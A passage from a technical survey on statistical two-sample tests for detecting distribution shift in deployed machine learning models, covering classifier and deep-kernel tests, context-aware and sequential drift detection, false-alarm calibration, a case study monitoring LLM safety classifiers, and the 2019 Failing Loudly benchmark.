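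Lopez-Paz and Oquab used a network with a single hidden layer of 20 units. On samples of 25 to 10,000 values from the same normal distribution, its false alarm rate stayed within the intended 5%, apart from random variation. They also tested whether it could distinguish machine learning papers by topic, at α = 0.01 and with test sets of 138 to 394. The network detected the difference in all 500 trials for each of five pairs of topics, while a full kernel test detected it in 88% to 100% of trials. With two sets of papers on the same topic, the network raised an alarm in 0.2% of trials. It also distinguished positive from negative facial expressions in 99.7% of trials with 201 test images per sample, compared with 100% for the kernel test. As Kirchler and colleagues point out, such sample sizes count only the half of the data used for testing, so the faces experiment used 402 images per sample.

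In another experiment, they compared real photographs with images from generative networks. Using the pixels, all the tests separated the two almost perfectly, however good the generated images looked. The generated images contained faint checkerboard patterns. The tests became useful for ranking the generators only when they used features from a fixed encoder, a ResNet-34 trained on natural photographs, instead of pixels. A monitor with a fitted encoder could likewise raise an alarm over a harmless change in file compression.

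### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy gives confident and marginal predictions equal weight. A common variant instead compares the classifier's average raw score in the two samples. If the scores are normally distributed with slightly different means, the accuracy test needs about 57% more test inputs than the test on means to reach the same power.

*Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) shows that both versions are kernel tests. Let f(x) be the classifier's score, positive for one sample and negative for the other. The kernel f(x)f(y) has an MMD equal to the absolute difference between the two samples' mean scores. A kernel that equals 1/4 when both scores are positive and 0 otherwise has an MMD equal to the distance of the accuracy from 1/2. In each case the training half determines a single function, and the test half is used only to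 check whether that function's mean differs between the samples. With a richer kernel, the training half could be used to learn a representation and the test half to choose the function, which would be the witness function of the MMD.

### Deep kernels

Liu and colleagues propose the kernel

k(x, y) = [(1 − ε) κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε] q(x, y),

where φ is a neural network, κ is a Gaussian kernel on its features, and q is a Gaussian kernel on the original inputs. Training adjusts the network's weights, both bandwidths and ε, which lies between 0 and 1. Adding ε and multiplying by q makes the whole kernel characteristic even if φ gives different inputs the same features. The factor q also keeps very distant inputs from counting as similar. This guarantees consistency, though if φ fails, the test may need an impractical number of images to detect anything through q.

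The network could be trained to maximise the MMD itself, but multiplying a kernel by ten also multiplies its squared MMD by ten, without changing the test's decisions. Liu and colleagues instead maximise

J = MMD² / σ,

where σ/√n is approximately the standard deviation of the MMD² estimate when there is a shift and each sample has n inputs. This isn't the null standard deviation used to compare the two routes earlier. In terms of the quantity h from the kernel test, σ² is 4(E[h₁₂h₁₃] − E[h₁₂]²), with subscripts for the pairs of inputs that enter h, and it can be estimated from the same kernel values as the MMD.

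The ratio tracks power because the estimate is approximately normal when there is a shift. If the test raises an alarm whenever n times the estimate exceeds a threshold r, its power is approximately

Φ(√n J − r/(√n σ)).

The first term grows with √n and the second shrinks, so in large samples the kernel with the largest J has the most power. Suppose J = 0.2 and r/σ = 5. With 100 test inputs in each sample, the terms are 2 and 0.5, and the power is 0.93. With 400 in each, the terms are 4 and 0.25, and the power is above 0.999. In small samples the second term matters more, and the kernel with the largest J may not have the most power.

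J has to be estimated on the training half, and a network with hundreds of thousands of weights could fit noise. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true J uniformly over a bounded set of kernels whose σ stays away from zero. If one kernel is best, the kernel that maximises the estimate therefore approaches it as the data grow. For N inputs in total, a lower bound on power from the same proof is largest when the training set grows in proportion to (N√log N)^(3/4), which suggests that the share used for training should fall as N rises. The result ignores imperfect optimisation and doesn't give the constant of proportionality, so an operator can't use it to decide how to divide 200 images.

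The table gives the power of four of the tests at α = 0.05. The optimised Gaussian kernel learns only its bandwidth from the training half.

| Comparison | Test inputs per sample | Classifier accuracy | Classifier mean score | Optimised Gaussian kernel | Deep kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real and generated MNIST digits | 200 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| Real and generated MNIST digits | 400 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
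| Particle collisions with and without Higgs bosons | 3,000 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Particle collisions with and without Higgs bosons | 8,000 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 photographs | 1,031 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.74 |

The deep kernel's advantage is large for images and small for the collisions, which are each described by only four measurements. CIFAR-10.1 is a later attempt to collect new photographs in the same way as CIFAR-10, so the shift between them is subtle. An earlier classifier test by the creators of CIFAR-10.1 had failed to detect it. Each test used a separate training set. In the CIFAR comparison, this set had 1,000 photographs from each source, and in the others it had as many inputs as the test set.

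The deep kernel's false alarm rate averaged 5.1% for the collisions and 5.7% for the digits. The published p-value formula leaves out the 1 usually added in a permutation test, which could explain some of the excess over 5%.

Liu and colleagues changed the kernel and the training objective separately to find out where the improvement comes from, and averaged the test power over four datasets. The deep kernel reached 0.60 when trained as an ordinary classifier, 0.65 when trained to maximise the MMD, and 0.76 when trained to maximise J. A linear kernel trained to maximise J reached 0.70, so the objective seems to have mattered more than the form of the kernel. When both kernels were trained as ordinary classifiers, the linear one did better than the deep one, with a power of 0.66.

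### Comparing means in a hidden layer

Kirchler and colleagues keep the linear kernel and try to avoid the split. They run both samples through a network φ with H units in its last hidden layer and compute D, the difference between the two mean vectors. For samples of n and m inputs, the deep MMD statistic is

S = (nm/(n + m)) ‖D‖².

The deep Fisher discriminant statistic also takes the features' variances and correlations into account,

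T = (nm/(n + m)) Dᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ D,

where Σ̂ is the pooled covariance matrix, with a small adjustment if it has no inverse. If two features with variance 1 have correlation 0.9 and the mean of one moves slightly, the Fisher statistic gives the change about five times as much weight.

If the network is fixed and there is no shift, √(nm/(n + m)) D is approximately normal with mean zero and covariance Σ, by the central limit theorem. S is then approximately a weighted sum of squared standard normal variables, whose weights are the eigenvalues of Σ. The matrix inverse in T makes all the weights equal to 1, so T approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with H degrees of freedom. Kirchler and colleagues use this chi-squared approximation for T. For S they use permutation because it was faster than evaluating the weighted sum.

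The formula is useful when an operator wants very few false alarms. At α = 0.00005, a permutation test needs at least 19,999 shuffles before it can raise an alarm. In a million trials on audio clips, with 50 clips in each sample, the Fisher test's false alarm rate stayed below the nominal level for α as low as 0.00005. But the approximation is poor when H is large relative to the sample sizes, so Kirchler and colleagues first reduce the features to √((n + m)/2) principal components. With 200 inputs in each sample, only 14 components remain. This reduction may discard the low-variance directions that Tveten found to be more sensitive on average in his simulations.

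A linear kernel compares only means, so neither statistic gains power if a feature z keeps its mean of 0 while its variance rises from 1 to 4. A network that also computed z² would detect the shift, since the mean of z² rises from 1 to 4. In general, if p and q differ, the function that equals 1 where p has the higher density and −1 elsewhere has a different mean under the two distributions. A large enough network can approximate this function. Training the network to maximise the length of D pushes it towards such functions, so choosing the features from data restores consistency.

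### Training on a related task

The data for training need not come from p and q. Kirchler and colleagues prove that a network trained on samples from two other distributions, p′ and q′, also gives a consistent test if these are close enough to p and q. Their condition can be written in terms of total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

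TV(p, p′) + TV(q, q′) + η < TV(p′, q′),

where η is an allowance for imperfect training. The theorem also requires p′ and q′ to have bounded support, and the network to grow at a suitable rate with the sample size.

A monitor has reference data, so it can take p′ = p. The operator might simulate a shift, for instance by blurring the reference images, and use the result as q′. The condition then requires the real shifted distribution to be closer to the simulated one than the simulated one is to the original. The operator can't check this in advance, and Kirchler and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem gives no explicit way to choose the related task. They recommend splitting the data when there is plenty of it. Liu and colleagues similarly object that features from a related task help only if they happen to suit the difference between p and q.

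The experiments used networks trained on other data, mostly as ordinary many-class classifiers. Kirchler and colleagues say that the consistency guarantee doesn't cover the autoencoder they also tried. Strictly, it doesn't cover the many-class networks either, because the theorem assumes a network trained to separate two samples. The tests are therefore examples of the fixed-encoder approach, and their results show how well a test can perform with a good fixed encoder and no data split.

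The comparisons were between hard-to-distinguish groups, with 1,000 runs each and α = 0.05:

- two songs with amplitude modulation and added noise, using a network trained on the album's other tracks
- Boeing 737s and 747s, using a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet
- positive and negative facial expressions, using the same ResNet-152
- Irish wolfhounds and Scottish deerhounds, using a small network trained on 118 other breeds
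- blue-winged and hooded warblers.

Sample sizes ran from 10 to 1,000 for the songs and from 10 to at most 200 for the images. Kirchler and colleagues claim that their tests missed differences up to 35 percentage points less often than the closest competing method. They don't say which experiment the figure comes from, and they plot error rates against sample size. The figure is the largest gain they observed, so it is a poor guide to the typical gain. On the songs, their tests had high power even with few clips, while the kernel tests needed far more data. On the aircraft, every method that used the neural features did considerably better than the kernel tests on pixels. Those pixel tests used 48 by 48 greyscale images, and larger images hadn't improved their power.

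The quality of the encoder can't explain the advantage over the two methods that used the same pretrained features. One, the classifier test, had to set aside some of its data to train a logistic regression. The other applied a Gaussian kernel to the features and, for images, set the bandwidth by the median rule, so it used all the data. Kirchler and colleagues suggest that their tests did better than both on the dogs because they could adjust to the test data without splitting it. That can explain the advantage over the classifier test, but not over the Gaussian kernel test, which didn't split the data either. On the faces, another kernel method appeared to do best with very small samples, but its false alarm rate was above 11% with 10 images and above 8.5% with 15.

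The Fisher test also distinguished brain scans of 490 healthy people from those of 314 people with Alzheimer's disease, with a p-value of about 0.0001, using an autoencoder trained on 1,413 scans from a different project. Comparing 811 carriers of one variant of a gene linked to the disease with 152 carriers of another gave a p-value of 0.014. These results show that the encoder kept traces of both differences, but they don't measure the test's power because the trials weren't repeated.

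*Towards Visually Explaining Statistical Tests with Applications in Biomedical Imaging* (Javanbakhat, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) uses the deep MMD statistic, S, to find which inputs caused a rejection. An input's influence score is the fall in S when that input is removed. One experiment compared a group of 200 squares with a group of 40 squares and 160 ellipses, using an encoder trained only on hearts. In the mixed group, the median score was correctly positive for the ellipses and negative for the squares. Removing the highest-scoring images also raised the p-value, but this is weaker evidence because those images were chosen for contributing most to S. A second method traces S back through the network to produce a heat map of each image, which an operator can inspect after an alarm.

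### When the target sample is small

A monitor usually has thousands of reference inputs and a few hundred target inputs. *LOTTERY* (2026) argues that splitting fails here because the encoder learns mostly noise from its few target inputs and too few are left for the test. More reference data can't solve the problem. In the Kirchler statistics, the factor nm/(n + m) acts as the sample size. With 10,000 reference inputs and 200 target inputs, it is 196, and halving both samples reduces it to 98. With 100 target inputs, even an unlimited reference sample would raise it only to 100.

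Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, compared fitted and fixed encoders at α = 0.10. The shifts were a change of hospital for heart disease records, the CIFAR-10.1 photographs, and a change of hospital for microscope slides of lymph nodes. The table gives the detection rates for 10, 20 and 50 target inputs, in that order.

| Method | Heart disease records | CIFAR-10.1 | Lymph node slides |
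|---|---|---|---|
| Black box shift detection | 0.13, 0.22, 0.46 | 0.07, 0.05, 0.12 | 0.16, 0.38, 0.87 |
| Classifier test | 0.15, 0.51, 0.98 | 0.03, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.11, 0.59, 0.59 |
| Deep kernel | 0.09, 0.12, 0.27 | 0.24, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.42, 0.62, 0.69 |

The classifier test was clearly best on the heart disease records. With 50 slides, BBSD detected the change most often, although its encoder never saw a target image during training. On CIFAR-10.1, the deep kernel detected the shift 74% of the time when Liu and colleagues had about 2,000 images from each source, but with 50 images none of the three tests detected it much more often than the intended false alarm rate. The deep kernel's detection rate on CIFAR-10.1 also fell as the target sample grew, which suggests that the problem was unreliable training more than a lack of data.

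One remedy is to repeat the random split several times and combine the p-values. *A Two-Sample Test of Text Generation Similarity* (2025) does this after proving that a single split can reduce power. The p-values are strongly dependent because they come from the same data, which rules out Fisher's method. One of the paper's methods for combining them estimates the dependence from the test statistics of the M splits. If these statistics are standard normal with a common correlation ρ, their sample variance has expected value 1 − ρ, so 1 minus the observed variance estimates ρ.

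*Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* lists three ways to avoid splitting the data: learning from other data, as Kirchler's tests do; using all the data and correcting the null distribution for the choice of kernel, as in selective inference; and combining tests over a fixed collection of kernels, as MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE do. *Neural Wasserstein Two-Sample Tests* (2026) still splits the data and leaves open whether the loss of sample size is unavoidable. It trains networks to find projections on which the samples lie far apart, then takes the largest statistic over several settings. The null distribution of that maximum has a known large-sample form, so the test needs no permutations.

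Comparisons between splitting and non-splitting methods depend on how they count the data. *Two-Sample Testing via Path-based Inference* (2026) gives every method the same total number of inputs, including those used for training. It trains a separate generative network on each population and compares the two networks on held-out data. *Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests* (2026) also lets non-splitting methods use the whole sample. One version of its test gained power quickly on the Blobs data and, in one set of trials, consistently beat the other splitting methods, including deep kernels and classifier tests.

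*LOTTERY* proposes learning the encoder from reference inputs alone when a monitor has few target inputs. This leaves all the target inputs for the test, but the encoder must again be chosen without knowing what the shift will be.

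## When the stated false alarm rate holds in deployment

Even an encoder trained only on data from before deployment needs a separate reference sample. This is one of four conditions behind a stated false alarm rate of 5%:

- The encoder was not fitted to the reference inputs.
- The reference sample matches the traffic that the operator regards as normal.
- The inputs are exchangeable, as independent draws are.
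- The operator runs only one test.

A monitor that tests one window after another breaks the last condition by design.

### Reference inputs the encoder has not seen

A classifier is usually more confident on its own training images than on new ones. Suppose its top probability exceeds 0.99 for 95% of the training images, but for only 80% of new images from the same clinic. An operator uses 10,000 training images as the reference sample and tests windows of 200 new images. The true Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) gap is at least 0.15, while the threshold at α = 0.05 is 0.097. The test would raise an alarm on at least about 97% of windows, even though the clinic's images have not changed in distribution.

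Encoders trained without labels can also overfit. If an operator fits PCA to 1,000 noise images, each with 784 pixels of variance 1, the variance along the first component is about 3.6 for those images but 1 for new noise images. PCA overfits less on real images because a few directions account for most of their variance. *Drift Detection*, a documentation page for Seldon's Alibi Detect library, advises operators to hold out the reference sample, using PCA as its example. The advice also covers detectors that learn a kernel or a classifier.

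Few measurements of the effect exist. NannyML, a monitoring software company, simulated a deployment with housing data in *Why Relying on Training Data for ML Monitoring Can Trick You*. Alerts rose sharply with the training data as the reference, and there were fewer with the test data. The article plots the alerts but doesn't give counts, and the alerts come from estimates of the classifier's performance, not from a two-sample test.

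A classifier fitted to the inputs it compares can separate them even when they come from the same source. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026), a linear classifier learned to separate two random groups of 300 and 200 embeddings from the same source. It reached 94% accuracy on those embeddings, but its AUROC on held-out ones was 0.53, barely better than guessing.

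### Correlated inputs

Suppose the 200 images in a window come from 40 patients with five images each, and some feature has a correlation of 0.5 between images of the same patient. The mean of that feature then varies more from window to window than the mean of 200 independent images would. For m inputs in groups of g with correlation ρ inside each group, the effective sample size is

m / (1 + (g − 1)ρ).

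Here the denominator is 3, so the 200 images estimate the mean as precisely as 67 independent images would. A two-sided test of means at α = 0.05 that assumes independent images sets its threshold at 1.96 times the standard deviation calculated under that assumption. The true standard deviation is √3 times that value, so with a large reference sample the false alarm rate is about 26%. Adding more patients with five images each doesn't lower this rate.

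The false alarm rate is even higher for video because nearby frames are correlated. If successive frames have a correlation of 0.9 that decays geometrically with the gap between them, 200 frames carry about as much information as 11 independent ones, and the false alarm rate is about 65%.

A weak correlation can raise the false alarm rate as much if it extends across the whole window, as when one news story affects an hour's traffic. With ρ = 0.01 between every pair of 200 inputs, the denominator is again 3. With 2,000 inputs it is 21, and the false alarm rate rises to about 67%. Larger windows make this problem worse because they reduce only the independent part of the noise.

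When patients have repeated images, the operator could keep one image per patient, which leaves 40 independent inputs. It is better to keep all the images and permute whole patients, so that each patient's images always receive the same label. If the patients are exchangeable, this restores the exact false alarm rate. Permuting groups can't help when the whole window has a common cause, because the target sample then contains only one group. For chat traffic, Leong suggests sampling across independent sessions, but warns that subsampling at session boundaries doesn't by itself make the inputs exchangeable.

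### Change beyond what a known context explains

Often the operator knows why a window differs from the reference sample. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) gives the example of a camera whose reference images come from both day and night. A night-time window may contain only wolves and owls, and an ordinary test will detect the difference every night. An operator who lowers the test's sensitivity to stop these alarms will also miss changes that matter, such as owls in a daytime window.

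Their null hypothesis is that the features have the same distribution given the context, for every context that occurs in deployment. The context could be the time, the weather or the proportions of known subgroups, and its own distribution may change freely. Comparing the night-time window only with night-time reference images would be enough in the camera example. Their method also handles gradual changes in the mix of contexts:

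1. Fit a classifier that estimates e(c), the probability that an input with context c belongs to the target sample.
2. Hold out some of the target contexts, for instance 25%. For each one, estimate the squared MMD between reference and target features given that context, using mainly inputs with similar contexts, and average the results.
3. Relabel every input at random, giving it the "target" label with probability e(c), and recompute the average. Repeat this many times.
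4. Take the p-value from the position of the original average among the recomputed ones.

Suppose the reference sample has 500 day images and 500 night images, and the target sample has 200 night images. Then e(c) is 200/700 for night images and 0 for day images. Each relabelling gives the target label to about 200 of the 700 night images and to no day image. An ordinary permutation would put day images in both groups, so the original split would look extreme even if night images hadn't changed.

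The reference sample must contain every context that occurs in deployment. The false alarm rate is only approximate, because the operator has to estimate e(c). The method still assumes that inputs are independent once their contexts are known, which fails if, for example, the context is the time of day and the sample includes five X-rays of one patient.

In simulations with a one-dimensional context, even a slight narrowing of the context distribution badly disrupted the false alarm rates of conventional tests, while the new test remained calibrated. Cobb and Van Looveren also tried selecting reference inputs to match the target contexts and then running an ordinary MMD test. This worked well with one context variable but had less power than the new test, because an ordinary MMD also compares inputs from different contexts, which adds noise.

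A harder experiment used ImageNet photographs in six broad classes, with a classifier's predictions as the context. The target windows contained only some of the predicted classes, a change the test was supposed to ignore. The context-aware test controlled false alarms, but the matching method no longer did, because it had to estimate densities in six dimensions. The context-aware test had more power than an ordinary MMD test when the photographs within one or two of the six classes changed, and about equal power when three or more changed.

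The choice of context determines which changes the test ignores. If a classifier's outputs were the exact label probabilities p(y|x), label shift would not change the distribution of images given those outputs. A hospital that used them as the context would therefore get no alarm for the January pneumonia outbreak, which is the kind of shift that black box shift detection is designed to detect. The hospital could still get an alarm for a new X-ray machine.

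### A year of weekly tests

With 52 independent weekly tests at α = 0.05, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%, and the expected number is 2.6.

The tests are not independent if every window is compared with the same reference sample, because any chance error in that sample affects every comparison. If the test statistic is a difference in means, the statistics for two windows of m inputs each, tested against the same n reference inputs, have correlation m/(n + m). This is 0.5 when n = m, but only 0.02 with 10,000 reference inputs and windows of 200.

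Dependence doesn't change the expected number of false alarms, but it concentrates them in fewer deployments. Suppose the feature is normal and n = m. If the reference mean equals the true mean, 0.6% of windows raise a false alarm. If it is two standard errors away, 22% do, for as long as the operator keeps that reference sample. About 5% of reference samples have means at least that far away. Dependence lowers the probability of at least one false alarm in the year from 93% to about 63%, but the average stays at 2.6, so deployments that have any false alarms average about four. A larger reference sample reduces this variation between deployments.

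Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, tried to measure how false alarms accumulate by simulating months of daily tests on census data. The results are hard to trust. The MMD test at α = 0.05 raised about 9 alarms in 1,500 tests without drift, when a valid permutation test should raise about 75. Singh drew the daily batches from the same dataset as the reference, which makes the two more alike than independent samples and may explain part of the shortfall. The counts in the table are also identical with and without a Bonferroni correction, although Singh writes that the correction reduced false alarms substantially.

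### Dividing the level across tests

The Bonferroni argument for features also applies to windows. If each of 52 weekly tests has level 0.05/52, or about 0.00096, the probability of any false alarm during the year is at most 5%. The shared reference sample doesn't affect this guarantee.

For a single feature and equal sample sizes, the stricter significance level raises the KS threshold by 44%, so the operator needs about twice as many inputs in each sample to detect the same gap. A permutation test needs at least 1,039 shuffles to reach that level.

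A monitor without a planned end date can use a smaller significance level each week, so that the levels never sum to more than 0.05. With a level of 0.05/(t(t + 1)) in week t, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. By week 52, however, the level is about 0.000018, and a permutation test requires more than 55,000 shuffles to produce a p-value that small.

### Calibrating the time between false alarms

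Many operators can tolerate an occasional false alarm and can instead set the average run length, which *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) defines as the expected time until a false alarm when there is no change. Its name in Alibi Detect is the expected run-time. For independent tests at level α, it is 1/α tests.

The calculation is harder for a sliding window, which drops its oldest input and is tested again whenever a new input arrives. Consecutive windows of W inputs share W − 1 of them, so if one window raises no alarm, the next is unlikely to. A constant threshold set for the first test therefore gives a lower, unknown false alarm rate in later tests.

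Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021), in *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates*, find the thresholds by simulation:

1. Set aside 2W − 1 of the N reference inputs at random, and keep the others as the reference sample.
2. Feed the set-aside inputs through the detector as a stream without a shift, which produces W successive windows.
3. Repeat this with many random selections.
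4. For each successive window, choose the threshold that a fraction α of the simulated streams exceed, counting only streams with no earlier alarm.

After W tests, the threshold stays constant. If the simulation is accurate, the probability of a false alarm at every step is α, given that none has occurred before, and the expected run-time is 1/α.

The set-aside inputs must be removed from the reference sample. Otherwise the simulated windows would resemble the reference more closely than real ones will, and the thresholds would be too low. Cobb and colleagues call this the window-sharing bias. Earlier methods avoided this bias by settling for a lower bound on the expected run-time, but the actual run-time could be orders of magnitude longer than requested, which delays detection of real shifts.

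The simulation needs a lot of reference data: Seldon recommends a reference sample about ten times as large as the expected run-time. A hospital that receives 200 images a week and accepts one false alarm a year needs an expected run-time of 10,400 images, and so about 100,000 reference images. The expected run-time is only an average. If the false alarm probability is the same at each step, there is a 63% chance of a false alarm before that time has passed.

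### Tests that remain valid at any time

An anytime-valid test keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm at or below α, however long it runs. One version consists of a series of bets against the claim that there is no shift. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) describes such a detector for encoded inputs. The detector scores each new input by its distance from the nearest earlier input in the encoded space. The rank of this score among the scores for all inputs so far, with ties broken at random, gives a conformal p-value. If the inputs are independent and identically distributed, these p-values are independent and uniform.

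The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. A simple rule multiplies the wealth after each p-value p by

κp^(κ−1),

where κ is between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.3, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by about 7.5, and a p-value of 0.5 roughly halves it. The average multiplier for a uniform p-value is exactly 1, so the bet is fair when there is no shift. Ville's inequality then says that the wealth ever reaches 1/α with probability at most α. For α = 0.05, the monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20.

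A bettor's wealth can shrink almost all the time even when the bets are fair. With κ = 0.3 and no shift, it typically shrinks by about 40% per input. After 1,000 such inputs, the bettor would need about 250 consecutive p-values of 0.01 to recover the losses. More cautious bets lose wealth more slowly, but a monitor that runs for years still needs a way to restart.

One solution is to start a new bettor at every input and add up all the bettors' wealth. Without a shift, the expected total when the monitor stops is at most the expected number of inputs it has seen. A process with this property is called an e-detector. If the monitor stops only when the total reaches 10,000, the expected number of inputs before a false alarm is at least 10,000. Restarting therefore replaces a limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm with a limit on how often false alarms occur.

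A fixed reference sample weakens a betting test's false alarm guarantee. Leong simulated a test that bets on whether a classifier's average score has changed. Over 500 prompts without a shift, the false alarm rate was 0.0% to 0.8% when the test used the true average. The rate was 1.0% to 4.5% when the test estimated the average from 500 reference scores, and 0.2% to 2.2% with 2,000. All these rates are below the nominal 5%, but over a longer stream the test would be more likely to mistake sampling error in the reference average for a shift.

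### Safety classifiers as a worked case

Leong's study monitored four classifiers that estimate the probability that a prompt to a language model is unsafe. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation are small text classifiers, while Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma are language models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. The main monitor applied a KS test to this probability alone, so it needed no correction across features.

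Each simulated stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. The first 100 or 200 scores were the reference sample, and the monitor compared them with a sliding window of the same size after every new prompt. To set the threshold, Leong ran the monitor 50 times on up to 500 harmless prompts, recorded the largest KS statistic from each run, and took the 97th percentile of those maxima. This threshold accounts for the overlap between windows and controls the probability of a false alarm during a whole stream, not in a single test.

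The table gives the share of separate no-shift streams with an alarm and the average detection delay, measured in shifted prompts. The delays combine both window sizes and exclude runs with an alarm before the shift or in the paired no-shift stream.

| Classifier | False alarms | Paraphrased prompts | Mixed-language prompts | Public jailbreaks | Adversarial suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.5% | 28 | 32 | 24 | 37 |
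| Text-Moderation | 2.0% | 35 | 33 | 25 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 70 | 94 | 42 | 28 |
| ShieldGemma | 8.0% | 86 | 83 | 28 | 28 |

The monitor raised an alarm in all 800 shifted streams, but in 68 of them it did so before the first shifted prompt arrived. The average delay was 39.7 prompts with a window of 100 and 45.6 with a window of 200. Ordinary changes in traffic may take longer to detect, because the classifiers were built to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, and in this test most of the shifted prompts were harmful and all of the reference prompts were harmless.

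The false alarm rates are uncertain. The calibration streams overlapped, and one of them contained the same 500 prompts as every no-shift stream in the evaluation. Some were also shorter than 500 prompts, which tends to lower the maximum and therefore the threshold. Even with 50 independent streams, a threshold at the second-largest maximum would have an average false alarm rate of 3.9%, with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. Such noise could explain much of the difference between classifiers, but Leong didn't test this.

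The rates also apply only to short streams. Across the four classifiers, the monitor raised a false alarm on 5.6% of the streams with no shift. At that rate, a service that received a million prompts a day and restarted the monitor every 500 prompts would get more than 100 false alarms a day.

Leong applied a kernel test, MMD, to the classifiers' embeddings and set its threshold at α = 0.05 using 1,000 permutations of reference data. The test detected all 120 shifted streams in the first full window of 100 shifted prompts. Because the evaluation considered only full windows that began at the shift, no delay could be shorter than 100 prompts, and the delays can't be compared with the KS monitor's. The false alarm rates were 0% for ShieldGemma, 3.3% for each of the two small classifiers and 10% for Llama Guard 3. Each classifier had only 30 windows, so the 10% rate represents three alarms,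 which is compatible with a true rate of 5%.

The size of the reference sample affected detection as well as false alarms. In one test, harmful paraphrases gradually rose to 30% of the traffic. The KS monitor detected 4 of 10 such streams with 100 reference scores and all 10 with 500. The larger reference sample allowed a lower threshold, 0.187 instead of 0.292.

A KS test on a short window can't reliably detect a very small share of altered prompts. Leong compared it with CUSUM, which keeps a running total of small deviations, in a simulation with a target false alarm rate of 5%. To detect the shift in at least 80% of streams, the KS test needed 20% of prompts to be altered. CUSUM needed only 4%, but took about 930 prompts to detect the shift. The simulation drew the shifted scores from an approximate normal distribution and started every detector at the moment of the shift.

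Leong also replaced the uniform harmless prompts with a mixture of ordinary requests, conversations, code and creative writing. The KS monitor's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, mainly because of the creative writing. Calibrating the threshold on a representative sample of the mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%. CUSUM's false alarm rate approached 100% in one run of this experiment and hardly changed in another, and Leong could not reconcile the two results.

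Recalibration works only if the new sample contains no shift that the operator would want to detect. NannyML recommends updating the reference data regularly and taking it from a production period in which the model performed well, which requires labels for that period. Leong recommends a rolling reference window for long deployments. Both practices reduce alarms about harmless change, but when the reference sample is updated with recent traffic, a harmful change that is slow enough will become part of it and go undetected. An operator can also keep the original reference sample and test new data against both, dividing the significance level between the two tests.

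## Detection rates in the 2019 benchmark

Rabanser and colleagues circulated *Failing Loudly* in 2018 and published it in 2019 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The paper established the two-stage design, although most of the parts already existed. It added a systematic comparison of encoders and tests on the same shifts, and the use of BBSD well outside the label shift setting that Lipton and colleagues had designed it for. One conference reviewer had serious doubts about the paper but knew of no earlier work with the same analysis.

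The benchmark uses small images from old datasets, MNIST (1998, 28 by 28 pixels) and CIFAR-10 (2009, 32 by 32 pixels). Its classifier, ResNet-18, is a small image network from 2016. The detection rates are therefore better evidence of how the methods compare than of what a hospital should expect from a current encoder.

### The design

Rabanser and colleagues represented each image in six ways. Four reduced it to 32 features, using PCA, a sparse random projection, a trained autoencoder or an untrained one. The fifth used the ten softmax outputs of the ResNet-18, and the sixth used the raw pixels. They tested all six representations both with Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) tests under a Bonferroni correction and with a single MMD test. They also ran a chi-squared test on the ResNet-18's hard predictions and a binomial test on the accuracy of a domain classifier.

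They simulated ten types of shift by altering the target images:

- Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, 10 or 100, presumably on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255 (small, medium and large noise).
- Random rotations, translations and zooms. The settings were 10 degrees, 5% and 10% for the small version, 40 degrees, 20% and 20% for the medium one, and 90 degrees, 40% and 40% for the large one.
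- Adversarial images, which the fast gradient sign method produces by nudging every pixel in the direction that most increases a classifier's error.
- Removal of images from class 0, which is the digit zero in MNIST and aeroplanes in CIFAR-10.
- The medium image change applied to half of the images, together with removal from class 0.
- A target sample made up only of class 0, with the medium image change applied to some of it.

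For each type, the affected fraction δ was 10%, 50% or 100%. In the fifth item, δ is the share of class 0 removed, and in the last it is the share of images transformed. The target sample had 10, 20, 50, 100, 200, 500, 1,000 or 10,000 images, but the kernel tests used at most 1,000. Rabanser and colleagues repeated each experiment on five random splits of the data.

Rabanser and colleagues report detection accuracy, which they define as the share of shifted runs in which the test rejected at α = 0.05. Because it includes no unshifted runs, it is an average power and not an accuracy in the ordinary sense. The name seems to have misled them, since they underline every value above 0.5 and describe such values as better than chance. Chance is 0.05, the score of a test that ignores the data and rejects at random 5% of the time.

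### Overall rates

The table gives the percentage of shifts detected, averaged over both datasets and all ten types.

| Encoder | KS, 100 images | KS, 1,000 | KS, 10,000 | MMD, 100 images | MMD, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw pixels) | 36 | 54 | 72 | 28 | 55 |
| PCA | 36 | 54 | 63 | 38 | 55 |
| Sparse random projection | 27 | 55 | 68 | 31 | 54 |
| Untrained autoencoder | 33 | 56 | 77 | 43 | 61 |
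| Trained autoencoder | 38 | 55 | 69 | 38 | 59 |
| Softmax outputs (BBSD) | 47 | 70 | 79 | 35 | 50 |

Softmax outputs with KS tests were the best combination with 100 or more images. The best kernel combination used the untrained autoencoder and was 4 points behind at 100 images and 9 points behind at 1,000. Hard predictions did much worse than softmax outputs and detected 22% of shifts at 100 images, 46% at 1,000 and 57% at 10,000. The domain classifier detected 1% of shifts at 10 images, 21% at 100, 51% at 1,000 and 67% at 10,000.

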